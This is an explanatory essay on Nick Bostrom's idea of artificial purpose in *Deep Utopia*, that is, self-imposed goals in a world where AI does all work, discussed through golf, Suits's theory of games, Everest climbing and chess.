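# Artificial purpose: Nick Bostrom on self-imposed goals in a solved world

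## The problem: what is left to strive for when machines do everything better

Artificial purpose is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a purpose that people create by adopting a goal, usually with limits on the permitted means, so that they have something to strive for. Golfers already do this. Bostrom thinks people might do it far more if artificial intelligence (AI) became better than them at everything, and he offers it as one of several answers to what would then give human lives a point.

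Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher with a background in physics and computational neuroscience, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about how advanced AI could end in catastrophe. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he considers the opposite case, in which people develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth. He asks what they would then do all day.

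Bostrom explores the question in a week of fictional lectures, one day to a chapter. An older, more curmudgeonly version of him gives the lectures, and three friends who have gatecrashed them talk them over afterwards at the public baths. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, warns that Bostrom defends no central thesis and hedges on several key questions. Bostrom says much the same in *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, explaining that he designed the book as an experience to put readers in a position to think for themselves. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Bostrom sometimes plays devil's advocate by giving an objection to one of the students. Artificial purpose is therefore best read as an answer that Bostrom tries out and finds promising.

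Bostrom deliberately assumes that things go well. In the interview he names three problems that stand between the present and such a world. The alignment problem is getting AI systems to do what people want. The governance problem is stopping people from using obedient AI for war, oppression and the like. The third is the ethics of digital minds, since some AI systems may themselves come to matter morally. He thinks most effort should go into these problems, but he sets them aside in the book because he thinks somebody should at some point ask what comes afterwards.

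The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, finds it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control of such a world for long. He may be right, but Bostrom is asking what would be left to strive for if we did. Another of Hanson's objections is harder to dismiss, because any list of what would make life good in utopia partly reflects its author's tastes. Hanson expects the inhabitants of any such future to have values unlike Bostrom's, and he points out that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or vast numbers of descendants, which many people in other times and places have badly wanted.

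### From lost jobs to a plastic world

Imagine an accountant who loses her job when her firm hands its books over to an AI system. Before long, everyone else is out of work too.

There is reason to doubt this outcome. Nearly a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would grow four to eight times richer in a hundred years and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps a quarter less. They took most of the gain as consumption ("greed has triumphed over sloth"), and spent much of it on positional goods, which people want in order to have more than their neighbours. In his example, two billionaires each want the world's biggest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds one of 210 metres, and economic growth can never satisfy both.

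Bostrom therefore defines a solved world as one in which technology and good government have removed the practical problems that now call for human effort, not as one where everyone gets everything they want. Some wants would never be met, but they would not bring back the accountant's job. The wish for a longer yacht creates work for people only if they can build yachts better or more cheaply than machines can, and by assumption they can't. Bostrom expects something close to full unemployment, with a few exceptions where customers care that a human does the work. He suggested priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples to the interviewer Johnathan Bi in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025).

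Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. He told Kirkus Reviews that the discussion of future technology was stuck at a very superficial level. In the book, he treats the post-work problem as one that people could solve, though this would require a leisure culture, with schools and customs that prepare children for art, sport, nature, food, conversation and games instead of employment. The Economist, in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left*, pointed to groups that already live somewhat like this, including aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and the retired. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive, partly because of Bostrom's case studies of past leisure cultures.

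So the accountant takes up running, partly because she enjoys it and partly to get fit. Bostrom imagines nanobots, robots too small to see, that condition the body during sleep. She could wake up each morning as fit as any amount of training would have made her. Much leisure has a practical aim like this, and in what Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition, machines achieve every such aim better than people do. The result is deep redundancy, in which people lose their practical reasons for almost any effort, paid or unpaid.

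In a passage quoted in Anthony Cuthbertson's Independent article *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could even build "a perfect parent substitute", so parents who insisted on doing the job themselves might slightly harm their children. This claim concerns only what a parent's care achieves for the child. When Bi said that most people would still refuse to hand over the role completely, Bostrom agreed that there is value in continuing a relationship between two particular people, and that replacing the parent with a robot would lose that value even if nobody could tell the difference.

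Learning introduces the third step. Say the accountant wants to speak Portuguese. In a plastic world, a solved world in which people can also reshape their own bodies, minds and desires, she would not have to study, because an AI system could edit the language into her brain. Bostrom says the system would have to read the state of millions, billions or trillions of synapses, the connections between brain cells, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out which changes would add Portuguese without damaging what was already there or altering her personality too much, and physically make them. He calls this a task for mature superintelligence, and says that until then the best way to learn is the traditional one of reading, thinking and talking.

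The border between the second step and the third is blurry, since nanobots that condition a body are already reshaping it. Full plasticity adds control over desire and mood. If the accountant finds her new life dull, she can edit out the boredom. Nobody in a plastic world need feel bored or useless, so the case against living there cannot rest on how it would feel. The remaining worry, as Alexander puts it, is that people might feel happy and full of meaning, but their feelings might be "objectively wrong and contemptible". This is not a problem for someone who thinks that a life is good if it feels good from the inside. Bostrom takes pleasure seriously, as his list of values shows, but he also writes for readers who think a good life requires more than feeling good.

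### Purpose and shortcuts

In the Greenberg interview, Bostrom describes purpose as something worthwhile that a person has to exert effort over some period of time to achieve, and that draws on the person's different capabilities. On this description, the effort must be necessary. Before the nanobots were invented, the accountant could get fit only through months of training, so getting fit gave her a purpose. Afterwards, fitness is still worth having and training still draws on the same capacities, but she no longer has to train to get fit. Even if she chooses not to use the nanobots, training is optional as long as she could use them.

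The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's other examples: the breadwinner's pride in supporting a family, the wish to contribute to society, and small projects like educating oneself or redecorating the house. Greenberg gave an example from his own life. A friend told him that she still preferred discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that this was not true of all her friends. He wondered whether she would still prefer him in a year.

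One could object that the definition is too strict, since people put effort into many things they could skip and don't usually feel purposeless. If purpose required only that effort be worthwhile, not that it be necessary, deep redundancy would threaten much less of life. This objection seems right, though incomplete, and part of Bostrom's own defence relies on it. But the strict definition does capture something people mind losing, the sense that somebody or something needs them.

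Necessity also gives life structure in a more ordinary way. Bostrom compares people to insects, whose exoskeletons hold the "squishy bits" together and give them shape. People have always had to do things like earn the rent and brush their teeth, and he thinks these instrumental necessities serve as a kind of exoskeleton for the soul. Without them, it is unclear whether people would keep their shape or become what he calls "pleasure blobs". Necessity gives structure even to people who dislike their chores, such as an accountant who hates the job but still gets up at seven to do it.

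### Five rings of defence

Bostrom responds with what he calls five rings of defence, which are sources of value that could survive in a solved world. He does not count the end of disease, poverty and other suffering among them, though he thinks this alone might be reason enough to want such a world.

Pleasure is the innermost ring. Bostrom finds it intellectually uninteresting but suspects it may be the most important thing on the list. He also suspects that people who sneer at it might change their minds if they sampled what mature technology could provide. The second ring, rich experience, adds something to take pleasure in, such as beauty, a deep truth or the goodness of another being. Some traditional ideas of heaven consist of little more than these two rings.

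The third ring, autotelic activity, gets people doing things for their own sake, such as walking the dog or playing music. The fourth, artificial purpose, gives them goals to pursue. The fifth is sociocultural entanglement, Bostrom's phrase for ties to other people, traditions and communities that call for a person's own participation. He hopes to find some natural purposes there, meaning purposes that people have without inventing a goal just to have one.

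In the interview Bostrom combines the third and fourth rings, arguing that some activities may be valuable in themselves and that made-up goals allow people to engage in them. But the two are better considered separately. When the accountant strolls along the coast for pleasure, she has nothing to fail at, and if rain makes her turn back early, she has still had her walk. If she resolves to walk the whole coastal path within a month, she has to plan and keep going on bad days, and she may not make it. Her effort is necessary again because her goal rules out shortcuts. The fourth ring thus restores the "has to" that deep redundancy took away. It is much less clear whether it also restores the other half of the definition, that the thing achieved be worthwhile, since nobody needs her to reach the end of the path.

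Alexander reads the five rings as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Someone who objects to raw bliss can have great art, and someone who finds art too passive, and wants drama and a real chance of failure, can have sports and games. Bostrom adds the fifth ring for people who are still not content because they insist on making a difference to somebody else. He grants in the interview that artificial purposes may strike some people as "fake purposes in some sense". He presents them as only one of the five rings, and expects a good life in utopia to draw on the others at the same time.

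Hammerton questions how Bostrom's layers combine. He takes Bostrom to be arguing that lives in utopia, even if they fell short on meaning, might be rich enough in other respects to make up for it. Judging that requires an account of how to weigh pleasure, experience, activity and meaning against each other, which Bostrom does not supply. Bostrom also has to answer the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, on whose theory a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value, and people whose effort is wholly redundant produce none. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, and asks why that should not be enough. He builds a theory of meaning on which it can be, though Hammerton notes that he does not systematically defend it against its rivals. If Metz is right, people could keep busy with self-imposed goals and their lives could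 still fall short on meaning.

Bostrom raises the problem now mainly because civilisation may be nearing a point at which somebody has to decide what sort of future to aim for, and he does not want them to settle on the first idea they have. He told Greenberg that the book has a "secret purpose", to serve as preparatory reading for whoever makes that decision, whether in an AI laboratory, a government or some wider deliberation. Stephen Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay published by an institute of the AI company Google DeepMind, likewise argues that if AI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. Hammerton thinks Bostrom's point is excellent but regrets that he makes it in his opening pages and never returns to it.

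Bostrom's other reason would hold even if a solved world never arrived. He calls deep utopia a "philosophical particle accelerator", a way of creating extreme conditions to see what human values consist of. The runner now gets fitness, fresh air and a sense of achievement from the same five miles, so she can't easily tell which of them she runs for. If she could be fit without running, she would find out whether she still wanted to run.

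## Golf: a goal that includes limits on the means

Suppose the accountant takes up golf. Nobody needs a ball to go into a sequence of 18 holes, so the goal of golf is a clear example of one that people made up.

If a golfer only wanted the ball to have been in every hole, she could do it with little effort by carrying it round and dropping it in by hand, or by sending a robot. Golfers count neither as a round of golf, because their goal includes a limit on how the ball may get there. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom told Greenberg that people in utopia would have to "bake into the goal" a limited set of permitted means, as golfers already do.

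To make her effort necessary again, the goal must specify who hits the ball as well as require a club. A robot can swing a club too, and by assumption it swings better than she does. But if her goal is "I hit the ball into each hole with a club", no machine, however capable, could logically meet it for her, because she has to hit the ball herself.

In a plastic world, the accountant could also have a champion's swing edited into her brain and muscles overnight and go round the next morning in 60 strokes, all her own. That would meet the goal with hardly any effort. Bostrom addressed this case in 2025, talking to the podcaster Hala Taha in the Young and Profiting episode *How Entrepreneurs Can Win in an AI-Dominated World*. He imagined someone who resolves to reach a goal using only their own human capabilities, and so turns down a drug that would let them see the solution at once and a body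 that could run ten times faster. If the accountant adds this limit to her goal, she has to practise to reach it.

She must now make the effort to play if she wants to have played the round, but nothing so far gives her a reason to want that. Bostrom calls the goal arbitrary and says that he would "make myself want to do this". In a plastic world she could do that literally, by having a craving for golf installed, but that would explain only how she came to have the goal, not why it was worth having. Bostrom finds the reason in the activity. Golf requires eyesight, coordination and concentration, and if using these is valuable in itself, then a goal that requires her to use them is worth adopting. His case for artificial purpose therefore depends on whether playing has any value.

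### Suits and the grasshopper

The philosopher Bernard Suits had worked out most of this by 1978, when he published *The Grasshopper*. The book is a dialogue whose hero, the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, would rather die than give up playing games. Suits disagreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that the things we call games have no single feature in common. He summed up playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

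Suits's full definition of a game has four parts. The first is the prelusory goal, a result that can be described without mentioning any rules, such as the ball being in the hole. The second is the permitted means, here the club. The third is the rules, which forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that result, as *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006) explains. The fourth is the lusory attitude, Suits's term for accepting the rules because they make the game possible. *Grasshopper Theology*, an essay on Suits, points out that a player can have other motives as well. A professional who plays for prize money is still playing golf, as long as she also accepts the rules for the sake of the game.

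Suits then imagines a world much like Bostrom's. On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher describes it as a place where people who want a house only have to think of one, and mind-reading machines build it. Nobody there has to do one thing to get another. People face only obstacles they have chosen, so whatever they strive for, they are playing a game. Danaher distinguishes games by design, like golf, from games by default, like building your own house when a machine would do it for you. On this view, the accountant's fitness training became a game when the nanobots arrived, even if she didn't think of it as one.

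Bostrom's artificial purpose has the same structure as a game in Suits's sense. Suits's golfer forgoes the easy route to the hole, and Bostrom's also forgoes becoming a different sort of golfer. Bostrom gives games a smaller role than Suits, who considers them the ideal of existence. They are one of Bostrom's five rings, alongside pleasures and relationships that need no rules.

The third difference is scale. Bostrom told Taha that people in a solved world could create artificial scarcity in "pockets" where constraints remain. A golf course is a small pocket. He expects people to invent far more complex and beautiful ones, with constraints chosen to give them something to strive against. Knowledge could also be scarce. He suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for special occasions, like the last bottles of a good champagne. The mysteries would run out,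 since nobody can discover the same thing twice without erasing the memory of it, but the accountant can keep playing the same golf course.

### A purpose made up in order to have one

The accountant may say that she wants the ball in the hole because it gives her a purpose. But on Bostrom's definition, a purpose has to be worthwhile. If getting the ball in the hole is worthwhile only because wanting it gives her a purpose, her reasoning is circular.

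C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher of games, offers the best way out in *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019). He points out that people often take up a goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it. One of his examples is Sign, a role-playing game in which players have to invent signs and make one another understand them. At times, he writes, he forgets the story and is absorbed in the task. While the game lasts, he really wants to get his meaning across. He adopted that desire because he expected the struggle to be worthwhile, and he can give the desire up when the game ends.

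The accountant adopts the goal for the value of the struggle, and that value doesn't depend on the ball being in the hole, so the reasoning isn't circular. But she has to forget this while she plays. If she stood over a putt thinking it made no difference whether the ball went in, she would lose the absorption she came for.

Nguyen calls a goal disposable if a person can drop it without much damage to their lasting values or sense of who they are. In a commentary on Nguyen, Elisabeth Camp doubts that games are very special in having such goals. She replies that ordinary life is full of them, since people take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for their health or to meet others. This makes artificial purposes look less strange, because most of us already have a few.

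Another critic, Elijah Millgram, questioned whether players deliberate about their goals at all. In *Games Unlike Life*, Nguyen answers that they do so when they consider which games to play, much as they might choose among works of art. So the accountant can have good or bad reasons for choosing golf over bowls, even though there is no reason to want balls in holes as such.

Nguyen's account suits an afternoon's game better than a lifelong purpose. A parent who supports a family can't swap that goal for another at will, and much of what people fear losing is a purpose they couldn't drop. Golf can become that kind of purpose for someone who devotes thirty years to it, but then it is no longer a disposable goal in Nguyen's sense and needs a different defence.

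### What would anyone play?

Suits thought games would have to keep boredom away in his utopia, and he urged people to begin the immense work of devising them now. In his paper *Endless Summer*, Christopher Yorke complains that nobody can say what these games would be. Danaher pieces Yorke's argument together from across the paper: a utopia can move us to act only if we can understand what it would be like. We can't understand Suits's utopia without a clear idea of its games, and we have none, so it can't move us.

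Yorke reaches the second of these steps by elimination. Suits stipulates that nobody in utopia suffers harm or wrong, which Yorke thinks excludes boxing and Russian roulette, and also games like Diplomacy, where players have to lie to do well. The games also can't be boring, which rules out noughts and crosses, because anyone can learn never to lose, and Snakes and Ladders, because the players' choices make no difference. Yorke even rules out chess, arguing that people with endless time would exhaust it, and concludes that the remaining games must be very unlike any we know.

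Danaher thinks Yorke eliminates too many games. Boxing would be less objectionable if doctors could undo every injury, as they do in Star Trek. Bluffing in Diplomacy is hardly lying, because nobody at the table expects the truth. A game that people will one day solve can entertain them until they do, and then they can move on to another. And a machine's solution to a game might be too complicated for any human to follow, so the game would stay as open to human players as before.

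The last of these replies would fail in a plastic world, where people could alter their minds until they understood the solution. They would have to decide not to, so the accountant's clause about using only the mind she has matters for chess as much as for golf.

Yorke also argues more broadly that we can't understand a world with no practical needs at all. Suits's own utopians still have to eat and to avoid boredom, and Yorke thinks that creatures with no such needs would no longer be human. Danaher replies that Suits probably had in mind a world with few practical needs rather than none, and that the very rich already live in something close to it. He is less sure that such a world would last, because people readily turn wants into needs. Once food and shelter were free, he says, they might pursue status just as urgently.

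Bostrom is better placed than Suits to answer this criticism, because his main example is a game that people already play. He also sees no need for us to design the games in advance. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he told Max Raskin that as a boy he and his friends invented a new game almost every day, changing the rules whenever they weren't fun. He thinks "we might all be like children again", and that machines could help make up the games if we want them to, though we would have to play them ourselves.

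Yorke's complaint applies more strongly to what Bostrom says about boredom. He told Taha that people who had edited out the feeling of boredom might still lead boring lives. He described a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass on a college lawn and is thrilled by it every day. Most of us would still think that something was missing. Bostrom hopes that people could do better by taking part in a super-Shakespearean drama, played out across a whole civilisation, in art forms as far beyond us as music is beyond a dog. The picture is appealing, but it concedes Yorke's point, because we can't look forward to art we can't understand. The concession does little damage to Bostrom's position because, unlike Suits, he isn't recommending a particular utopia. It would be a bigger problem for anyone who used the drama as a reason to aim for one.

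### Achievement that nobody needs

A hole in one has no practical benefit, even if the purpose is real and the games are good. Thomas Hurka has done the most to explain why it might matter anyway. In the New Statesman (2019), he argues that fun can't be the whole explanation because it doesn't account for our admiration of great players or the pride people take in having played well. He thinks the rules of a serious game make its goal difficult by absolute standards, not just more difficult than it would otherwise be. Drinking tea through a six-foot straw is harder than drinking it from the cup, but it isn't hard enough to be proud of. Breaking par is hard enough, so it counts as an achievement, and Hurka considers achievement a good in human life generally.

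In *Games and the Good*, Hurka adds a second source of value. A golfer who accepts the rules for the sake of the game chooses a difficult activity partly because it is difficult. Hurka thinks that difficulty makes the activity good, and that it is also good to choose a good thing for the property that makes it good. Having the ball in the hole is worth nothing, so all the value of golf lies in the process.

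John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, thinks that Hurka has picked the wrong good and that what matters most in games is play. On Hurka's view, the accountant needs to become quite good at golf, whereas on Tasioulas's she could play badly with three friends and still get most of what golf offers. *Games and the Good Life*, a later paper, finds some merit in both views but argues that each misdescribes play. Bostrom doesn't have to settle the matter, because his third and fourth rings accommodate both views, though only Hurka's explains why the striving should be hard.

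*All Play and No Work?* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Ethics, rejects the retreat into games. It mainly criticizes Suits and Danaher. Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that work is structurally bad and getting worse, and that people should withdraw from it into a world of games. *All Play and No Work?* focuses on work that people value for itself, such as science, philosophy and art. It argues that if AI does this work more efficiently, people will have less incentive to do it, and humanity could lose the skills. It also makes the stronger claim that the mere existence of such AI systems would undermine the meaning and value of the work for those who carried on.

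Suppose a biologist spends ten years finding out how an enzyme works, when an AI system could have told her in an afternoon. Her work was as difficult as it would have been without AI, so on Hurka's account that part of its value is intact. But she wanted to find out something that nobody could otherwise have known, and anyone could have got her result by asking an AI. Hurka's theory doesn't make up for this loss. He says that the value of games is all in the process because their goals are trivial, and her goal was not trivial. Without AI, her work would also have had a valuable product, but AI has made her contribution to that product unnecessary.

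The accountant doesn't have this complaint. A robot that holes every tee shot takes nothing away from her, because getting the ball in the hole was never valuable in itself. People still play chess, decades after programs overtook the best human players. AI doesn't threaten games because they don't produce anything useful, which also makes them a poor substitute for research.

Someone defending Bostrom could reply that useful achievements depend on trouble. A surgeon's skill is worth more than a golfer's because the patient is ill, and a world that kept such achievements available would have to keep the illnesses too, which few patients would accept. This reply seems good for medicine and most other work that relieves hardship, but weaker for philosophy, pure science and art, where nobody has to suffer for the work to be worth doing. *All Play and No Work?* focuses on these cases. It concludes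 that the threat gives us a prima facie reason to slow the development of AI, meaning a reason that others could outweigh. The cures that AI might bring would count against slowing it.

### People who have only just lost their work

Miloš Agatonović (2025) objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He argues that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation, and that Bostrom, in his thought experiment, overlooks its intrinsic tie to meaning and value in human life. The charge of overlooking it seems unfair, since Bostrom wrote a long book about what would happen to meaning and value if work disappeared. The claim that the tie is intrinsic is more interesting, but whether it holds depends on what Agatonović means by work. If he means paid employment, then children, monks and the retired are counterexamples. If he means the effortful use of one's powers, then a hard enough game could count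 as work, and artificial purpose would be a way of keeping it. The objection succeeds only if work has to meet a real need, which brings it close to the biologist's complaint.

In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Lucas Scripter (2026) examines a narrower claim, often made in reply to fears about automation, that people can find the goods of work in hobbies, family, civic life or games. Danaher goes further and says these sources are better because they come without bosses and hierarchies. Scripter accepts that meaning has no necessary connection with paid work, but he denies that this helps people while many have lost their jobs and many others still have them.

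Scripter's argument is partly about society. Where people treat a job as the mark of a respectable adult, those without one come to see themselves as failures, however rich their hobbies. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who linked the loss of working-class jobs in the United States to a rise in what they call "deaths of despair". On their account, the jobs had supported a whole way of life, including marriage and community, and losing it did more harm than losing the money. The argument is also about the individual. Scripter says meaning builds up over a person's life, so one source can't simply replace another of equal merit. An accountant with twenty years in the profession has colleagues, habits and a reputation among people who can judge her work, and she would have to build these up again at a golf club.

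Scripter grants Bostrom that these harms may not arise in a world where nobody has worked for a long time. Artificial purpose is therefore a better answer for the accountant's great-grandchildren than for her. But if meaning builds up over time, it can also build up around golf. After twenty years at the club, she will have friends, old rivalries and a record she is proud of, and she may mind losing those as much as she once minded losing her job.

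## Everest with rescue always possible: can self-imposed limits hold?

Mount Everest is a harder test of artificial purpose than golf because the climb is painful and can be fatal. Nobody needs to stand on top of it, as The Independent noted in explaining Bostrom's idea, yet people find meaning in getting there.

Suppose the accountant decides to climb Everest. In a solved world she could ask a machine to put her on the summit, or to turn her into someone who could run up in half an hour. She can rule these out just as she ruled out carrying the golf ball to the hole. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten review, compares them to hiring a helicopter, which everyone already regards as cheating. Rescue is a harder problem. She knows throughout the climb that if she falls into a crevasse, she only has to ask and she will be back in bed.

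The climb can give her a purpose only if she keeps to her limits when she is cold, exhausted and frightened. The result also has to be uncertain, because she would have little to strive for if she knew beforehand whether she would reach the top. And she has to want the summit enough to keep walking. Golf rarely tests these conditions, since she loses only an afternoon if she plays badly.

### Keeping the rescuers out

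In golf, the accountant's limits applied only to her own actions. Limits of that kind are enough for a climber who wants to reach the summit on her own feet, because she meets her goal if she gets there without help, even if help was available all the way. A climber who wants real danger can't get it this way. Even if she resolves never to call for rescue, she can save herself by breaking that resolution as long as a call would work. How much danger she is in depends on what other people and their machines would do, and she can't change that by changing her goal.

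*Deep Utopia* mentions, almost in passing, zones where utopia is suspended. Rescue machines stay outside, and anyone who dies inside stays dead. Alexander says these are the only sentences in the book that he liked without reservation. He asks what should happen if a climber dying in a crevasse shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. She could have agreed on a safe word beforehand, but then rescue would still be available, which is what she came to escape. Alexander leaves open whether the law should allow zones without a safe word.

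Binding herself in advance would give the climber the danger she wanted and spare her the temptation to call for help whenever the climb became miserable. But it would also let her earlier self overrule her later one. People sometimes have good reason to accept this, as Odysseus did when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. His wish to be untied came from a spell that soon wore off, and he lived to be glad that they had ignored him. The dying climber may be thinking clearly, and if nobody comes, she will not live to be glad of it. The case for holding her to her choice is therefore much weaker.

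Alexander also imagines people who spend a century as Napoleon in a simulation, with little or no memory of their previous lives. Forgetting would make the limit almost unbreakable, because people can't call for help if they don't know it's available, but it would also take away their chance to change their minds.

Most climbers probably don't need anything so drastic. They already make the climb safer by carrying radios and oxygen, watching the weather and turning back when it worsens. They mainly want something very hard to do, and Hurka's account of achievement, which rests on difficulty, doesn't require that failure be fatal. A zone where machines gave no help with the climbing but still pulled people out of crevasses would suit them well. Those who want the danger for its own sake would need a zone without rescue, and other people would have to agree to stand by while some of these climbers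 died.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, recommend "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide by democratic deliberation how much is enough. They argue that human brains evolved under scarcity, so extreme abundance could make people worse off, and that the unlimited pursuit of pleasure can leave people unable to enjoy anything. They would use AI for work that people dislike, such as data entry and dangerous labour, and keep it away from work that gives people joy and meaning, such as teaching, caring, art and research. They are writing about today's economy, which they think pursues growth at the expense of human wellbeing and the environment. Many of their limits, such as caps on data centres' energy use, are unrelated to giving people something to strive for.

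A collective limit can make effort necessary in a way that a private one can't. If a community reserves teaching for humans, its teachers don't have to pretend that they are needed, because their pupils have nobody else to teach them. But if a machine would have taught them better, the pupils learn less so that their teachers can have a purpose, whereas the climber in the crevasse took the risk for herself. O'Neill and colleagues can reasonably reply that human teachers still offer much that machines don't. That reply would be weaker in a solved world, and the community would have to justify the loss to the pupils.

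### When the computer already knows the result

Alexander doubts that sport would survive a full understanding of the human body. In his example, a weightlifter sends off a sample of her genes and receives a perfectly accurate estimate of her potential. Scientists have also found the best training programme for each set of genes. She enters her estimate and programme into a computer, which calculates exactly how much she will lift after one year, two years and so on. Only a few people with extremely rare genes can hope to win, so they compete to follow the programme most exactly, and one loses the gold medal to another because she missed a session for a funeral.

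The computer in this example predicts what people will lift if they train, but not whether they will train, and that may leave enough uncertainty for an amateur. Someone who signs up for a marathon can already get a fair estimate of her finishing time, but she can't look up whether she will keep training through the winter. A more powerful computer might predict that too. She could then choose not to look, as people avoid hearing the score of a match they plan to watch later, although this gets harder if everyone around her knows the prediction.

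Competition offers a better reply, because the knowledge that spoils weightlifting would also help organisers find evenly matched rivals. Chess players already do this with the Elo system, which rates each player on past results. A player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Players with equal ratings each expect to score 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead expects about 0.91, which makes for a dull game. The formula predicts results very well over thousands of games, but it can't be used to predict which of two equal players will win a particular one.

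Handicaps work in a similar way. The accountant can play golf against a much better player if she subtracts some strokes from her own score. But a handicap only helps if the adjusted result is still unpredictable. If the weightlifting computer is never wrong and everyone keeps to the programme, subtracting each person's predicted lift from the actual one leaves everybody tied at zero. Organisers could add luck, but the contest would then be a lottery, and nobody could be proud of winning it. Games in which people respond to one another can stay unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can't predict a player who chooses at random, even if he knows she is doing it. Football, poker and fencing combine some of this unpredictability with a good deal of skill. Alexander accepts that team sports would be harder to solve than weightlifting, and that a model might have to give probabilities.

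Alexander also worries about enhanced bodies. The richest athlete could buy the best robot body and win, and parents who want a champion could order a child with engineered genes. Sport would need something like a surveillance state to keep such advantages out, and he thinks it would be hard even to define an unfair advantage. Most of what passed for talent would come from finding loopholes in the definition.

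Having athletes compete in identical bodies could solve part of this problem, just as some motor races give every driver the same car. Nobody would have to decide what counts as a natural body. In a plastic world, though, minds are as easy to alter as bodies, so the organisers would also have to standardise concentration, courage and reaction time. The more they standardised, the less credit the winner could take. Alexander instead suggests zones where everyone gets a randomly chosen biological body, nobody understands genetics or training, and people can only "lift and hope". That would bring back the uncertainty, but people would have to give up knowledge that was once hard to gain.

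### Passion on demand

High on the mountain, the accountant will want to stop. In a plastic world, she could remove the pain and breathlessness, but that would be another shortcut that made the climb easier. Or she could strengthen her desire for the summit, so that she suffers just as much but keeps going. The second change seems closer to what a coach does.

A strong enough desire to climb without rescue could even replace a zone where rescue is suspended, because a climber who can't want to be rescued won't call for help. But this has the same drawbacks as binding herself in advance, and it is also dangerous, because wanting to turn back often keeps a climber alive.

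If people can install a desire at will, there is also a question about what that desire is worth. Bostrom takes an example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which a character named Peer lives as software and can rewrite his own enthusiasms. Peer has made himself love carving furniture legs. He has carved well over a hundred thousand of them, and each one delights him.

Like Bostrom's man who counts blades of grass, Peer is never bored, but his life still looks boring to a reader. Peer is the more interesting case for artificial purpose because his work takes skill and he has a standard to meet. He pursues a goal by his own effort and wants it very much, so if something is still missing, setting a goal and wanting it aren't enough.

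Peer's enthusiasm for carving chair legs doesn't depend on anything about the legs. He would be just as happy carving the same leg again or counting grass, if he had set himself up that way. One could call it snobbery to think less of his carving, since a village woodturner who had happily made chair legs for forty years would strike most people as a lucky man. But people sit on the woodturner's chairs, and he would probably lose interest if they stopped.

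Repetition alone can't be the problem either. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom says that a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be worth as much as one a century earlier, whereas a person might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare within a few decades. Tea only has to be pleasant, but the table legs would have to be interesting to justify Peer making them the centre of his life.

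It therefore seems sensible for the accountant to use engineered desire to strengthen a wish she already has reason to hold, much as people join a running club to make sure they go running. She would be wise to leave her capacity for boredom alone, since boredom might be the first sign that she no longer gets anything from climbing the mountain.

### Ten thousand rivals for the mountain

All of this assumes that people will be free to set aside a mountain for climbing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts it. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that Bostrom underplays positional goods and control over others, which technology can't supply to everyone. Evolution would make both matter more. It needs only heritable traits that affect how fast things reproduce, and advanced AI systems could have such traits. A system that can copy itself and pass on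 a stable design starts a lineage. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, their numbers grow exponentially, and even beings with no interest in reproducing have to compete with them for resources.

Schwitzgebel grants the optimists 99.99% of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99% of the speed of light, but points out that this is still finite. The volume of a region expanding at a constant speed grows with the cube of time, so a population that keeps doubling at regular intervals will eventually outgrow it. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy may then have to compete for it with ten thousand other superintelligences. He doesn't predict that the competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. But he guesses that any future without competition would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage would restart it.

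If he is right, nobody will need to invent difficulties. But a struggle between superintelligences would give someone like the accountant nothing to do, because her effort would make no difference to who won. Machines would fight for her inch of ground, just as they would build the billionaire's longer yacht. She could take part only by becoming something like a superintelligence herself, and then she could no longer limit herself to the abilities she was born with. Competition would also work against self-imposed limits in general, since a lineage that keeps a mountain free for slow climbers gives up resources that another will use to grow.

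The claim about instability is the weak point. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom described a "singleton", a world coordinated at the highest level, and said that the transition to advanced AI might be the most likely way for one to arise. A singleton could stop a runaway lineage before it spread, and it could also protect the mountain. It is hard to know whether it could do this forever, and the power it would need is alarming in itself.

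### Chess, old video games and mathematics

People already pursue some things that machines do better, such as chess. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today a program on an ordinary phone can beat anyone. People still play one another, and they accept a rule that nobody may consult a program during a game. Organisers check players for hidden devices. The rule applies only during games, and serious players routinely use programs to prepare.

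Chess is therefore good evidence that a self-imposed limit can last for decades even when everyone has easy access to a chess engine. It tells us less about a solved world, because most of the players also had jobs, families and other things to do, and few relied on chess to give their lives a purpose.

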